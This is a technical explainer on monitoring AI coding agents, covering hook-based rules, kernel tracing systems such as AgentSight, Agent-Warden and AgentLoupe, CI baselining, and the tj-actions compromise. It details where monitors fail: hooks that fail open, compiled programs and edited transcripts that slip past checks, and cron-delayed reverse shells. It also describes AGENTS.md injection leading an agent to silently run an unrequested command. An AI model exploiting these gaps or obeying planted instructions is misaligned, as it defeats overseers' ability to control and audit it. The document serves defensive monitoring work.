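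Rules for file tools are more dependable than rules for Bash commands. A call to Claude Code's Read tool has a field for the path, and Prempti resolves that path before comparing it with a list of sensitive locations. A Bash command such as `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` has no such field, so a rule has to search the command's text for the path. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* describes Prempti's coverage as strongest for structured tools such as Read, Write and Edit.

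The default rules deny access to SSH keys, cloud credentials and `.env` files, which often hold a project's passwords. They also cover file access outside the working directory, attempts to disable the agent's sandbox, new hooks and changes to the address of an AI service. Some of these are actions a developer might reasonably request. Grasso recommends starting in monitor mode, which logs what the rules match without enforcing them, and tuning the rules before blocking anything.

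Prempti is easy to install because it runs under the developer's account and needs no administrator rights. But the agent uses the same account, so another group of rules prevents the agent from stopping Prempti, running its control program or writing to its directory. To add a rule, the developer has to stop the service, copy the file into place and restart it. Falco warns that tool calls go unmonitored while the service is stopped.

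Grasso notes that if an agent compiles and runs a malicious program, Falco receives the commands `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, but nothing about what `main` does to the operating system. The self-protection rules have the same weakness, because a compiled program could try to alter Prempti's files without naming them in a tool call. Grasso also says that Prempti is not a sandbox and that an agent may find a route the hook does not cover. He recommends Falco's kernel sensor for monitoring system activity on Linux. His evidence that Prempti works is a demonstration in which it blocks one attempt to read a protected file and one attempt to write to one. This does not show how often Prempti would stop attacks or interrupt ordinary work.

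### Sysdig's rules for agent files and launch options

Sysdig's agent rules of March 2026 work from kernel events instead. They cover sensitive files, agent directories and launch options. Another rule detects when an agent is installed, which gives a security team an inventory of agents.

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex keep access tokens, session data and settings in `~/.claude/`, `~/.gemini/` and `~/.codex/`. Any program running under the developer's account can read these directories. Sysdig's rule fires when a process outside the agent's process family reads or writes there, regardless of which tool it uses. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that a stolen token gives an attacker access to the model account and a connection that may attract little attention. They cite SesameOp, malware that Microsoft documented in July 2025 and that received its commands through an OpenAI API.

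The rule depends on how Sysdig defines the process family. If the family includes everything the agent starts, a malicious install script run by the agent can read the tokens without setting off the rule. A narrower definition would catch the script but might also flag helper programs that the agent needs. Backup software and a developer opening the settings in a text editor could also cause false alarms. Sysdig lets users add exceptions and says it tuned the rules on production workloads.

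The rule for launch options checks the agent's command line for flags that turn off approval prompts or sandboxing, and can raise an alert before the agent has done anything. *Runtime security for AI coding agents* (Carter, 2026) gives the example of an option that permits unrestricted file writes. A developer might choose such a flag for an automated job, but an attacker could also add it by changing a shell alias or a build configuration. The alert should therefore include the parent process and the full command, so an analyst can find out where the flag came from.

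A rule that checks the command line misses protections that someone has weakened in a settings file. Sysdig has since added fields that address part of this gap. Its *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* includes fields for the session's effective approval mode, Codex's effective sandbox mode, newly allowed permissions, newly trusted projects, and added plugins, hooks and MCP servers. For some changes, it also includes the command that made the change.

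These fields no longer come from the kernel alone. Sysdig takes tool calls from hooks and reads some session details from the agent's transcript, then uses a session identifier to link them to system events. The additions are useful, but they weaken the original argument for collecting data from a source the agent cannot influence. A program that can edit the transcript may be able to make the monitor record a false approval mode, so an alert should show whether each fact came from the kernel or from the agent's files.

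### What hooks cover and how they fail

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all provide hooks, and GitHub documents them for its Copilot command-line agent. A policy written for one agent may not work the same way in another.

In Claude Code, a tool call normally continues if a hook's script crashes, has a mistyped path, or exceeds its time limit, which is ten minutes by default. The call still goes through Claude Code's normal permission checks. A script that exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, and returns no valid structured output does not block the call either. To block it, the script can exit with code 2 or return an explicit denial. Anthropic has added an `onFailure` setting that blocks the action if a command or web hook fails.

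If a failed hook always blocks the agent, an outage in the monitoring service could stop every developer's agent. It is reasonable to block when the failed hook enforces an important prohibition, and to let the agent continue when the hook only writes logs, though the missing records should still raise an alert. Administrators can deliver hooks through managed settings, which a developer's own settings cannot disable.

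The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Hooks* calls the Codex hook that runs before a tool call "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". The hook covered simple shell calls, file edits and MCP tools, but it missed web searches and some calls through a newer shell mechanism. If a monitor returned a verdict of "ask", which the hook did not support, Codex reported an error and ran the tool anyway. A Prempti-style rule meant to pause a command would therefore have let it through.

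A later version of Codex, 0.148.0, released on 17 August, lets hooks run in the background and call MCP tools directly (Vaughan, 2026, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*). Background hooks are convenient for logging but unsuitable for preventing an action, because the agent does not wait for them. Neither feature by itself covers the shell calls that Codex's hook used to miss. A team should run a harmless command through each of the agent's tools and check that a record appears.

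Hooks can also come from an attacker. Copilot's command-line agent automatically loads hook files from a repository's `.github/hooks` directory, so anyone who can change that directory may be able to run commands on a colleague's computer. Codex requires the user to review a new or changed hook before it runs, unless an administrator supplied the hook. This protects against unwanted hooks, but updating a monitoring hook can leave the monitor inactive until the user approves the change.

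### OpenTelemetry's unfinished vocabulary

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for exporting logs, measurements and traces (linked records of the steps in an operation). Its conventions for generative AI define common field names for model requests, tool calls and MCP traffic. In principle, a security team could use these names to search the records of several agents with one query.

OpenTelemetry's naming conventions for AI data are still changing. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. For example, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 changed how to name a tool call. The conventions now have their own repository, which is also in development, according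 to the software company TrueFoundry.

A renamed field can disable a detection rule without an error message, because a search for the old name returns nothing. OpenTelemetry asks existing software to keep its current version of the field names by default and let users opt in to the new one. This avoids a sudden change, but in the meantime two agents may use different names for the same thing. A team should keep the original record, note which version produced it, and translate the fields in one place that it can test after each update.

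According to Anthropic, Claude Code can export a structured record for each prompt, model request, request error and tool result, while traces are still in beta. *Claude Code*, by the monitoring vendor Last9, explains that the records for one user interaction share a prompt identifier. The main attributes of a tool result include the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took and the Bash command. Honeycomb, another vendor, notes that Claude Code sets many of the standard OpenTelemetry fields itself, and describes how to rename telemetry that does not conform.

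This export is useful for investigations but poor for prevention, because the tool-result record appears only when the tool has finished, and a reverse shell may stay open for hours. A hook that runs before the call, or a kernel record of the process starting, would provide earlier evidence. Last9 lists a prompt's main attributes as its length, the session and the user's email address, so a team that needs the prompt text would need to confirm that its own configuration exports it.

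### The log as a store of secrets

A detailed record of an agent's work can contain credentials that an attacker could steal. A developer may paste a password into a prompt. An agent may print a configuration file to diagnose an error, or put an access token in a command. If the monitor copies these records to a central server, a single break-in there could expose credentials from every developer in the company.

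GitGuardian's figures suggest that such copies are common. Its chief executive, Eric Fourrier, told Express Computer that developers' laptops in its beta programme held an average of 150 secrets each, and that 40% of those secrets were in AI directories or logs. He gave no sample size, and GitGuardian was promoting a product that finds and removes these secrets. The 40% may also combine different problems, because an agent's directory normally contains its sign-in token, whereas a database password in an old transcript is probably there by accident. The figures are a good reason for a company to scan its own machines, but they do not establish how common the problem is outside the beta programme.

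The safest time to remove a secret is before the record leaves the machine. Sysdig redacts free-text fields in the tool input it collects, and Prempti keeps its logs on the machine unless the user forwards them. Local storage protects privacy, but an attacker with access to the developer's account might delete the logs. One solution is to send a redacted record to a server immediately and keep the full text locally for a short time.

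Redaction can miss secrets, because a program that searches for known password formats may not recognize a secret that is encoded or split into pieces. It can also remove evidence. If a monitor replaces every token with the same word, an analyst can't tell whether the token an agent read is the one that later appeared in an outgoing command. The monitor can preserve this evidence by replacing each secret with a keyed hash, a fingerprint computed from the secret and a key that the monitor holds. Two copies of the same secret produce the same fingerprint, and anyone who obtains the log without the key can't test guesses against it.

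In Claude Code, a monitoring script run as a hook inherits most of the agent's environment variables, which may include credentials. If the script writes its whole environment to a debugging file, it could expose them. Prompts can also contain customers' data or private remarks, so only a few investigators should be able to open the full text. Developers should know what the company collects, who can read it and when it is deleted.

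### A minimum set of records

A team that cannot keep everything should start with the following records. On a build runner, each record should also identify the workflow and job that produced it.

- At the start of each session, record the agent and its version, the user, the machine, the launch command and the approval and sandbox modes. An analyst needs these to know which protections were active.
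- For each request, record the time and the session and prompt identifiers, and keep the text in a restricted local store for a short time. The text is the best evidence of what the developer wanted.
- For outside material that the agent reads, record its path or web address and a hash, and briefly keep the text as well. An attacker can change a web page after the agent has read it.
- For each tool call, record the redacted arguments, the result and the source of the approval. This connects a request to the first action the agent took.
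- For each process that descends from the agent, record its command line, start time and parent. These records cover install scripts and programs that the agent wrote. The start time is necessary because operating systems reuse process numbers.
- Record access to a short list of credential files, and writes to places where a program can make itself start automatically. This captures many of the most serious actions without logging every file in a build.
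- For each outbound connection, record the process, host name, address and volume of data. After a theft, this may be the only local evidence of where the data went.
- For each important credential, collect the audit log of the service that accepts it. The log can reveal misuse that takes place on another machine.
- For each change to the agent's instructions, settings, hooks, plugins or tool servers, record the old and new versions and the responsible process. An attacker's change may otherwise survive long after the team has removed the malicious package.
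- Record when the monitor starts, stops, fails or drops events. Without this record, an analyst may mistake a gap in monitoring for a quiet period.

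## Tracing a system event to the instruction behind it

Kernel events have no prompt identifier, so a team that also records the agent's exchanges with its model still has to match them to those events. For example, if a sensor reports that a shell has written to `/etc/crontab`, which lists a Linux machine's scheduled commands, an analyst needs the model reply that requested the write to find out why it happened.

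Three research systems use eBPF on Linux to trace system events in different ways. AgentSight (August 2025) infers the connection between an event and an instruction from ancestry, timing and matching text. Agent-Warden (September 2026) marks every process and file that an agent has influenced. AgentLoupe (October 2026) also uses marks, and each mark identifies where in the agent's exchanges with the model it came from.

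### AgentSight: matching replies with events

A network monitor cannot read the encrypted traffic between an agent and its model provider. But the agent's machine encrypts each request and decrypts each reply, usually by calling a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the library's functions for sending and receiving data, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. The probes copy each request just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. Replies often arrive in many small pieces, which AgentSight puts back together.

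Other probes record kernel events, including new processes, opened files and network connections. A busy machine produces too many of these to keep, so AgentSight discards most of them inside the kernel. It maintains a tree of the agent's process and all its descendants, and passes on only their events.

Zheng and colleagues join the two streams using three signals:

- Process lineage connects an event to the agent if the process responsible descends from it.
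- Temporal proximity connects an event to a model reply if the event follows within a short window, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching connects them if a file name, web address or command in the reply reappears in a system call.

If a reply includes a request to run `curl https://example.com/data.json`, and a descendant of the agent starts `curl` with that address 80 milliseconds later, then lineage, timing and matching text all link the event to the reply. All three are present less often once a program has been running for a while. Suppose the reply includes a request to run `npm test`, and 40 seconds later a test opens a file that the reply never mentioned. The time window has closed and there is no text to match, so only lineage links the event to the reply.

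Timing is also less useful when several agents work at once. In one case study, Zheng and colleagues monitored six subagents developing software together and recorded 3,153 events, even after AgentSight had merged related ones. Two replies can easily arrive within half a second of each other in such a session. Zheng and colleagues claim that the three signals together establish causes "definitively", but they do not explain how AgentSight identifies a cause when the signals conflict.

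Argument matching also depends on the command reaching the shell exactly as the model wrote it. This is a fairly safe assumption on Linux, where Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers and found that every command arrived unchanged. On Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained double backslashes, embedded blocks of text or at least 1,000 characters. A monitor that compared text on Windows would therefore miss some true matches.

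After joining the events, AgentSight gives the trace to a second language model and asks it to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the attack in which a C project's README led an agent to upload `/etc/passwd`. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37. The second model rated the trace as a likely attack because the agent's actions did not fit the task of building the project.

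This is encouraging, but it is a single attack of a kind that suits AgentSight, because the agent obeyed the hidden prompt while it was running and the commands ran in its own process tree. The other two case studies concerned an agent stuck in a loop and the team of subagents. Zheng and colleagues did not report how the second model rated harmless builds, so the test does not show how often the model raises false alarms.

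AgentSight has more difficulty tracing a delayed attack. Suppose an agent adds a malicious command to `/etc/crontab` and exits. An hour later, cron, the system's scheduler, runs the command, which opens a network connection. AgentSight would discard these events because cron does not descend from the agent, and an hour is far outside its time window anyway. It would still have recorded the agent's write to the crontab, and the second model might have raised an alarm then. But an analyst who started from the network connection could not trace it back to the agent.

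### Agent-Warden: marks on processes and files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow influence through files instead of relying on timing. Their system marks the agent's process at the start and then spreads the mark by four rules:

1. A process started by a marked process is marked too, and it keeps the mark if it loads a different program.
2. If a marked process writes to a regular file, the file becomes marked.
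3. If a process reads from a marked file, the process becomes marked.
4. If a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

A file's mark is attached to its inode, the kernel's record of the file, so renaming the file does not remove the mark. Failed operations do not spread the mark, so a program that gets an error when it tries to read a marked file stays unmarked.

Cui and colleagues express the rules as a single equation. List all the processes and files in a fixed order, and let τ(t) be a row of ones and zeros in which a one means that the item is marked at step t. Let C(t) be a square matrix that describes the event at that step. It contains one 1, in the row of the item that has the influence and the column of the item that receives it. The marks at the next step are then:

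τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" replacing multiplication and "or" replacing addition. The product has a 1 for the receiving item only if the source was already marked. The symbol ∨ means "or" applied at each position in the two rows, so a marked item stays marked.

Suppose an agent, A, writes a file, F. Later a program, R, which A did not start, reads F and exits. R's parent is a script, P. Only the agent is marked at first, so the marks for A, F, R and P begin as (1, 0, 0, 0).

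| Event | Position of the 1 in C(t) | τ(t) ⊗ C(t) | New marks, τ(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes to F | row A, column F | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| R reads F | row F, column R | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| R exits | row R, column P | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The second event links R to the agent, no matter how much later R read F. But if R had read F before the agent wrote to it, F would have had a 0 in τ(t), the product would have been all zeros, and R would have stayed unmarked.

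At runtime, Agent-Warden updates a single mark for each event instead of building these matrices. It also sends a record of each new link to a program outside the kernel, which assembles the links into a graph. An analyst can follow the graph from R back to F and then to A.

The last row of the table shows how the exit rule can create a false link. Suppose R is the command `cat`, and P is a script that runs it and ignores the output. Nothing in F has affected P, but P is now marked, and so is every file that P writes afterwards. Cui and colleagues accept such errors because agents often work through helper processes that exit within milliseconds, and the rule keeps those helpers linked to later work. The rule also partly makes up for Agent-Warden's failure to track pipes, the channels through which a parent process often receives a child's output.

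A worse error can occur when the parent exits before the child. Linux then gives the child a new parent, which may be systemd, the program that starts most services on many Linux machines. Cui and colleagues note that the exit rule may link the child to systemd instead of the process that started it. Under the first rule, every service that systemd started afterwards would inherit the mark.

To test Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues gave an agent a fixed task with a known chain of events. The agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and then renamed it. A monitoring script, which the agent had not started, ran `cat` on the renamed file and later wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records model and tool calls from inside an application, did not record what the monitoring script did, but Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain.

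The researchers tested two versions of Agent-Warden. One keeps the marks in a table indexed by process number, and the other attaches them to the kernel's records of processes and files. Each version reconstructed the chain in all 30 runs on an x86-64 machine and all 30 on an ARM64 machine. Every run repeated the same preset scenario, so the results show that the software applies its rules consistently, but not how many unrelated processes it would mark during a normal day's work.

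Even a perfect graph would trace an event only to the agent, because Agent-Warden does not read the model's traffic. If the agent had handled fifty requests that day, the analyst would still have to work out which of them led to the event.

### AgentLoupe: labels that identify a chain of exchanges

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Like AgentSight, it reads the agent's traffic at the encryption library. An eBPF program searches each message for keywords found in model requests and replies. When the program recognises a new, independent prompt, it creates a numbered causal label, which the monitor attaches to the processes and files that the prompt affects.

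A new process gets the label of its parent, and a file gets the label of the process that writes to it. A program that later opens or runs the file gets the file's label. Labels also pass through network sockets from the sending process to the receiving one. Each event record already contains its label, a number, when it leaves the kernel, so software outside the kernel can group records by label without inferring which belong together.

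AgentLoupe has no exit rule, so it avoids the false links that the rule creates in Agent-Warden. However, AgentLoupe transfers a file's label to a program as soon as the program opens the file, whereas Agent-Warden does so only after the program has read some data. In AgentLoupe, a program could therefore pick up a label from a file it never read.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, an attacker asked Claude Code to set up an hourly job. The agent wrote a script containing a reverse shell and added a crontab entry to run it. Cron later started the script, which in this test opened a connection back to the same machine. The script had received a label when the agent wrote it, and cron's process inherited that label when it opened and ran the file. AgentLoupe could therefore connect the reverse shell to the agent's earlier work. The trace contained 165 log entries.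 A second model rated it threat level 5 with 0.95 confidence and identified both the scheduled job and the reverse shell.

The label was less precise than the design suggests. Bao and colleagues describe it as identifying a single interaction with the model, but all five interactions in this test belonged to one chain and shared a label. An analyst would still have to read the exchanges to find the one that produced the script. (On a build runner, the monitor would also have to identify the workflow step.)

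The second attack used AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read when they start work on a project. In one session, an agent added an instruction to the file to respond to an ordinary request by running the harmless command `echo hacked`. In a later session, the user made such a request, and the agent ran the command without mentioning it. The trace contained 126 log entries from the two sessions, which AgentLoupe linked through the label on AGENTS.md.

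This case also shows why each independent prompt gets a new label. If the second session had kept the label from AGENTS.md, every session that read the file would have merged into a single chain. AgentLoupe instead gave the user's request a new label and recorded the old one in a separate field, so the analyst can follow the connection without treating both sessions as one piece of work. AgentLoupe also does not let an older label replace a newer one or let labels carry over between sessions, but it records each blocked attempt as a possible connection.

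Users can reduce the number of labels further by making them expire after a set time. This is risky, because an attacker's scheduled job might run after its label has expired.

Bao and colleagues claim that AgentSight could not trace either attack. They base this claim on its published design, and ran AgentSight only to measure how much it slowed the agent. The claim is convincing for the scheduled job because AgentSight discards events outside the agent's process tree. The AGENTS.md case is less clear. AgentSight would have recorded both sessions, and its second model might have flagged that the agent ran a command nobody had requested, but AgentSight would not have linked that command to the earlier session that wrote the instruction. Bao and colleagues leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

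### The cost of kernel tracing

Zheng and colleagues advertise an overhead of less than 3% for AgentSight. That figure is an average over three tasks, one of which took 4.9% longer with the monitor running. Bao and colleagues timed AgentSight and their own system, AgentLoupe, on similar tasks, so the results can be compared. In the row for capture alone, AgentLoupe reads traffic and records events but does not spread labels.

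| System and tester | Understanding a repository | Writing code | Compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| AgentLoupe, capture alone | 1.7% | 3.1% | −0.1% |
| AgentLoupe, complete | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

Both tests of AgentSight found an average slowdown of 2.9%, but their results differ on every task. The teams used different machines and versions of Claude Code, and an agent's running time also depends on how quickly the model replies and how many turns the agent needs. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times, and Bao and colleagues ran each five times. In the first test, the 4.9% slowdown for writing code amounts to 1.1 seconds, which could easily come from a slow reply. The negative figure for AgentLoupe must also be noise, since recording events cannot make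 compilation faster.

The labels themselves appear to slow compilation, which took 24.78 seconds with labels switched on and 22.97 seconds without them. A compiler starts many processes and opens many files, and AgentLoupe has to check or copy a label each time, with few pauses for model replies to hide the delay. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *ActPlane*, which uses kernel labels to enforce rules. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% overhead to a replay of an agent's actions and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead rose to as much as 8.4%.

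Cui and colleagues report that Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% overhead. Their synthetic workload started processes and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times, without waiting for a model. On the ARM64 machine, both versions added 3.5%, with little variation over 90 rounds. On the x86-64 machine, they added 0.2% and 1.1% on average, but the results varied between rounds by more than these amounts.

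A developer working with an agent would hardly notice any of these delays. They matter more on a build server that compiles code all day. The percentages also exclude the fee for running the second model on each trace.

### When most files carry a mark

In a repository where an agent has edited most of the files, an analyst learns little from a mark that means "influenced by an agent". Suppose an agent reformats every source file on Monday. Agent-Warden's rules mark the compiler, the test runner and the backup program when they next read the code, and also mark the files they write. On Thursday, a test program sends a key to an unfamiliar server. The test program is marked, but if 95 of every 100 harmless connections also come from marked processes, the mark gives little reason to suspect the agent.

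Researchers had this problem, called dependency explosion, long before coding agents. *HOLMES* (2018) gives the example of a program that archives log files. If one log contains a few lines from an attacker's process, the program seems to depend on the attack, although it would have run anyway. *HADES* (2024) explains that dependency explosion arises in long-running processes because a monitor has to treat every input as a possible cause of every later output.

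A coding agent's actions are hard to trace to an instruction because the agent may read a hundred files and web pages before it writes a single file. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating incidents with AI agents, describes the dependency explosion as worse than in ordinary software, since anything in the model's input could have influenced any later action.

One remedy is to divide a long-running process into shorter units and track each separately. AgentLoupe does this by starting a new label for each independent prompt. Smaller units reduce false links but make it easier to miss true ones. *AgentKernel* (2026), a paper on an operating system for agents, describes the same trade-off. A single label for a whole session cannot miss a source within it but is too coarse for practical use. Separate labels for individual pieces of information are more useful, but an attacker may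 be able to disguise where a piece came from.

A file changed in response to more than one prompt also creates a problem for AgentLoupe. Suppose an agent adds a malicious line to a script in response to one prompt and reformats the script in response to a later one. The script would presumably now have the label of the later, harmless prompt. An analyst would have to notice the recorded connection to the earlier chain and follow it.

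Clearing marks has a similar drawback. Labels in ActPlane only accumulate, and its designers suggest starting a fresh subprocess without the inherited labels when there are too many. This would remove true links along with the false ones. For older tracing systems, *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) concludes that algorithms for pruning links only mitigate the problem, and that an attacker can sometimes exploit the algorithms' assumptions.

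A monitor can also miss links when data takes a route it doesn't record, and the three systems do not cover every way of reading a file or passing data between processes. AgentSight and AgentLoupe can read an agent's traffic only if their probes are at the right place in the agent's encryption code. Agent-Warden stores its file marks in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts. If a file has no mark, that is therefore only weak evidence that an agent was not involved.

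Nobody has measured how often the three systems create wrong links or miss true ones. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this for AgentLoupe and call for tests in which the true chains are known. Such tests would need to include ordinary work as well as attacks. For example, a researcher could run a week of builds, edits and backups in a repository full of agent-written files, keep an independent record of which process used what, and compare that record with the monitor's graph. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works and found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests a complete chain from an agent's sources to its actions.

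The ActPlane experiments come closest to measuring errors in linking system events to instructions, because they include harmless behaviour. Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 short sequences of agent work, 114 of which broke a project rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three systems that check an agent's tool calls. Its advantage was greatest when a script or subprocess carried out the forbidden action, which supports tracking agents in the kernel. But ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, and the researchers attribute 17 of these errors to rules that were too broad. The experiment tested decisions about rules, so it does not give an error rate for the links.

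### Why a correct link is not a verdict

Even if a monitor correctly links an event to an exchange with the model, the cause within that exchange may be unclear. AgentSight and AgentLoupe can retrieve the model's input, but neither can determine which passage led to the reply. A second model can only offer an interpretation of the cause.

Asking the agent why it ran a command does not establish which instruction caused it, because the agent's explanation is also generated text. *HANSARD* would store such explanations but not use them as evidence of cause. An investigator could remove the suspicious passage, run the exchange again and check whether the model still requests the command. Since a model can respond differently to the same input, this would take several runs with the passage and several without it.

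Knowing what caused an action doesn't establish whether anyone wanted it. If a developer asked an agent for an hourly backup to another server, cron would later run the agent's script, which would connect to that server. AgentLoupe would record the same kind of chain as in the reverse-shell attack, and the links would be equally correct.

Comparing the action with the request sometimes helps. In the AGENTS.md attack, the second model detected that the agent's command was unrelated to the user's request. In the scheduled-job attack, however, the attacker had requested the job, so the action matched the request. The analyst would have to know who made the request and whether that person was allowed to make it.

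Wang and colleagues distinguish information that influences an action from information that justifies it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector that treats a causal pattern as a sign of malice. In the attacks he studied, someone plants an instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent later retrieves it and sends data to the attacker. When the agent could obtain the instruction only through a logged tool call, it retrieved the instruction before sending the data in all 289 successful attacks.

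Harmless agents also look things up before they send messages. In tests with 13 models, treating this pattern as a sign of an attack produced false positive rates of 24.7% to 57.6%. If one case in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85% of the alerts would be real. Leong had earlier recommended the pattern as a first filter but withdrew the recommendation after these results.

Leong's study, a single-author preprint, uses logs of tool calls rather than kernel events, so its percentages do not apply to AgentLoupe or Agent-Warden. But a kernel monitor could easily have the same problem. A rule that raised an alert whenever an agent-written program connected to the network would catch the reverse shell, but it would also flag the backup script and any test that downloads data.

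## Monitoring agents inside build pipelines

A build pipeline runs nearly the same task repeatedly, which seldom happens on a laptop. If a test job has run 300 times and contacted the same two servers each time, a connection to a third server deserves attention even if nobody knows which instruction led to it. Comparing a run with earlier ones works well when the job consists of fixed scripts, but less well when one of the steps is a coding agent, because the agent does something different in each run.

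### What a job adds to an event

A monitor is "CI/CD-aware" if it attaches details of the job to each event and compares the event with earlier runs of the same job. Suppose a sensor reports that `python3` on a build runner has connected to `files.example.net`. EDR would normally supply the command line, the user account and the parent process. The table shows what a CI/CD-aware monitor could add.

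| Field | Value in this example | Use to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and commit | `shop-app`, commit `4f1c2a` | Identifies the code change to read first |
| Trigger | A pull request from an outside contributor | Shows whether a stranger could have influenced the run |
| Workflow, job and step | "Checks", "test", "Install dependencies" | Narrows the source to one script or action |
| Token permissions | Read access to the code | Limits what a thief could do with the job's token |
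| Earlier runs | No contact with this host in 60 runs | Shows that the connection is new |

StepSecurity sells a monitor of this kind called Harden-Runner. Its documentation, *Harden-Runner*, lists the job details it collects, including the repository, branch, commit, trigger, workflow and job, and the start and end times of each step. Harden-Runner also monitors calls to GitHub's API to work out the minimum permissions the job's token needs.

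Steps run one after another, so their start and end times are often enough to match an event to a step. The match can be wrong if a step leaves a program running in the background, because that program may open a connection during a later step. Process lineage is more reliable in that case.

An EDR product on a laptop can learn over months what is normal for that machine. A runner is short-lived and starts with no history, so the monitor has to store its baseline on a central server under the job's name. It also has to send its records off the runner during the run, before GitHub destroys the machine.

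The monitor must also start early. On GitHub's standard hosted runners, a team adds Harden-Runner as the first step of each job, and any job they miss runs without a monitor. On self-hosted machines, the team can instead build the monitor into the runner's image, so it covers every job.

A late alert is much less useful when a job has access to release secrets, so a monitor for release jobs should be able to block a connection as well as report it.

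Harden-Runner's coverage also depends on the operating system and the pricing tier. It matches events to steps on Linux, macOS and Windows, but it inspects encrypted web requests and flags suspicious processes only on Linux. The free version covers only public repositories and leaves out process and file events.

### Learning and enforcing a baseline

The simplest baseline is a list of the hosts that a job has contacted. Let Dᵢ be the set of hosts contacted in run i. After n runs, the baseline is everything in any of those sets:

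Bₙ = D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ

In the next run, the monitor flags any host in Dₙ₊₁ but not in Bₙ. The table shows a small test job over three learning runs and one checking run.

| Run | Hosts contacted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | github.com, registry.npmjs.org | Both hosts enter the baseline |
| 2 | github.com, registry.npmjs.org | No change |
| 3 | github.com, registry.npmjs.org, nodejs.org | nodejs.org enters the baseline |
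| 4 | github.com, registry.npmjs.org, files.example.net | The monitor flags files.example.net |

Harden-Runner has an audit mode and a block mode. In audit mode, the connection in run 4 would succeed and the team could investigate it afterwards. In block mode, the connection would fail. The software can refuse to look up a host's name, and it can also block traffic at the network level, which matters if a program connects directly to an IP address.

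StepSecurity's software recommends a list of permitted hosts based on the current run and past runs of the job. The team can put the list in the workflow file or in a central policy. Someone should check each host before accepting the list, because it would include any hosts that an attacker contacted during those runs.

A short learning period can also miss legitimate hosts. Run 3 might have contacted nodejs.org only because a stored copy of Node.js had expired. If a job contacts a host in 5% of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that none of 20 runs contacts it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 60 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. A team that switches to block mode too soon will break some builds, and developers may respond by permitting far more hosts than the job needs.

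A host name describes a destination only coarsely. Many unrelated customers may store files on the same cloud host, so a rule that lets a build download from that host may also let it upload to an attacker's account there. A monitor that records the method and path of each request can distinguish some of these uploads from legitimate downloads.

Harden-Runner also blocks known malicious hosts from a list that StepSecurity maintains. It blocks them even in audit mode, and a team cannot permit one by adding it to the team's own allowlist. This guards against a poisoned baseline, but only after StepSecurity has identified the host.

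### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, an attacker used a GitHub action, tj-actions/changed-files, to expose secrets on build runners. The action lists the files that a pull request or commit changes. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to an alert from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi. The attacker had obtained an access token associated with the project's bot account.

Workflows often refer to an action by a tag, such as `v45`, a label that the action's maintainers can move from one version of the code to another. The attacker moved the tags so that, on 14 and 15 March, every tag from v1 to v45.0.7 pointed to the same malicious commit, according to the vulnerability record in Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*. A workflow that used one of these tags fetched the malicious code on its next run, although nobody had edited the workflow.

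GCVE's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3*, a copy of the security advisory, describes what the code did:

1. It downloaded a Python script from gist.githubusercontent.com and ran it with administrator rights.
2. The script searched the memory of the Runner Worker, the GitHub process that carries out the job.
3. It encoded the secrets it found in base64, which represents data as ordinary text characters, and wrote them to the build log.

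The encoding can get a secret past GitHub's masking. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30066*, a fuller copy of the advisory, points out that anyone could then read the secrets in repositories with public logs. The attacker did not need a server to receive the secrets.

The exposed secrets included access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys, according to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and directed users to a corrected version, 46.0.1.

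The download came from a host that GitHub owns but where any GitHub user can publish short files. The host would be unlikely to appear on a list of malicious hosts, because blocking it would also block many harmless files. A team might even have allowed all of GitHub's domains in advance, since its builds depend on them.

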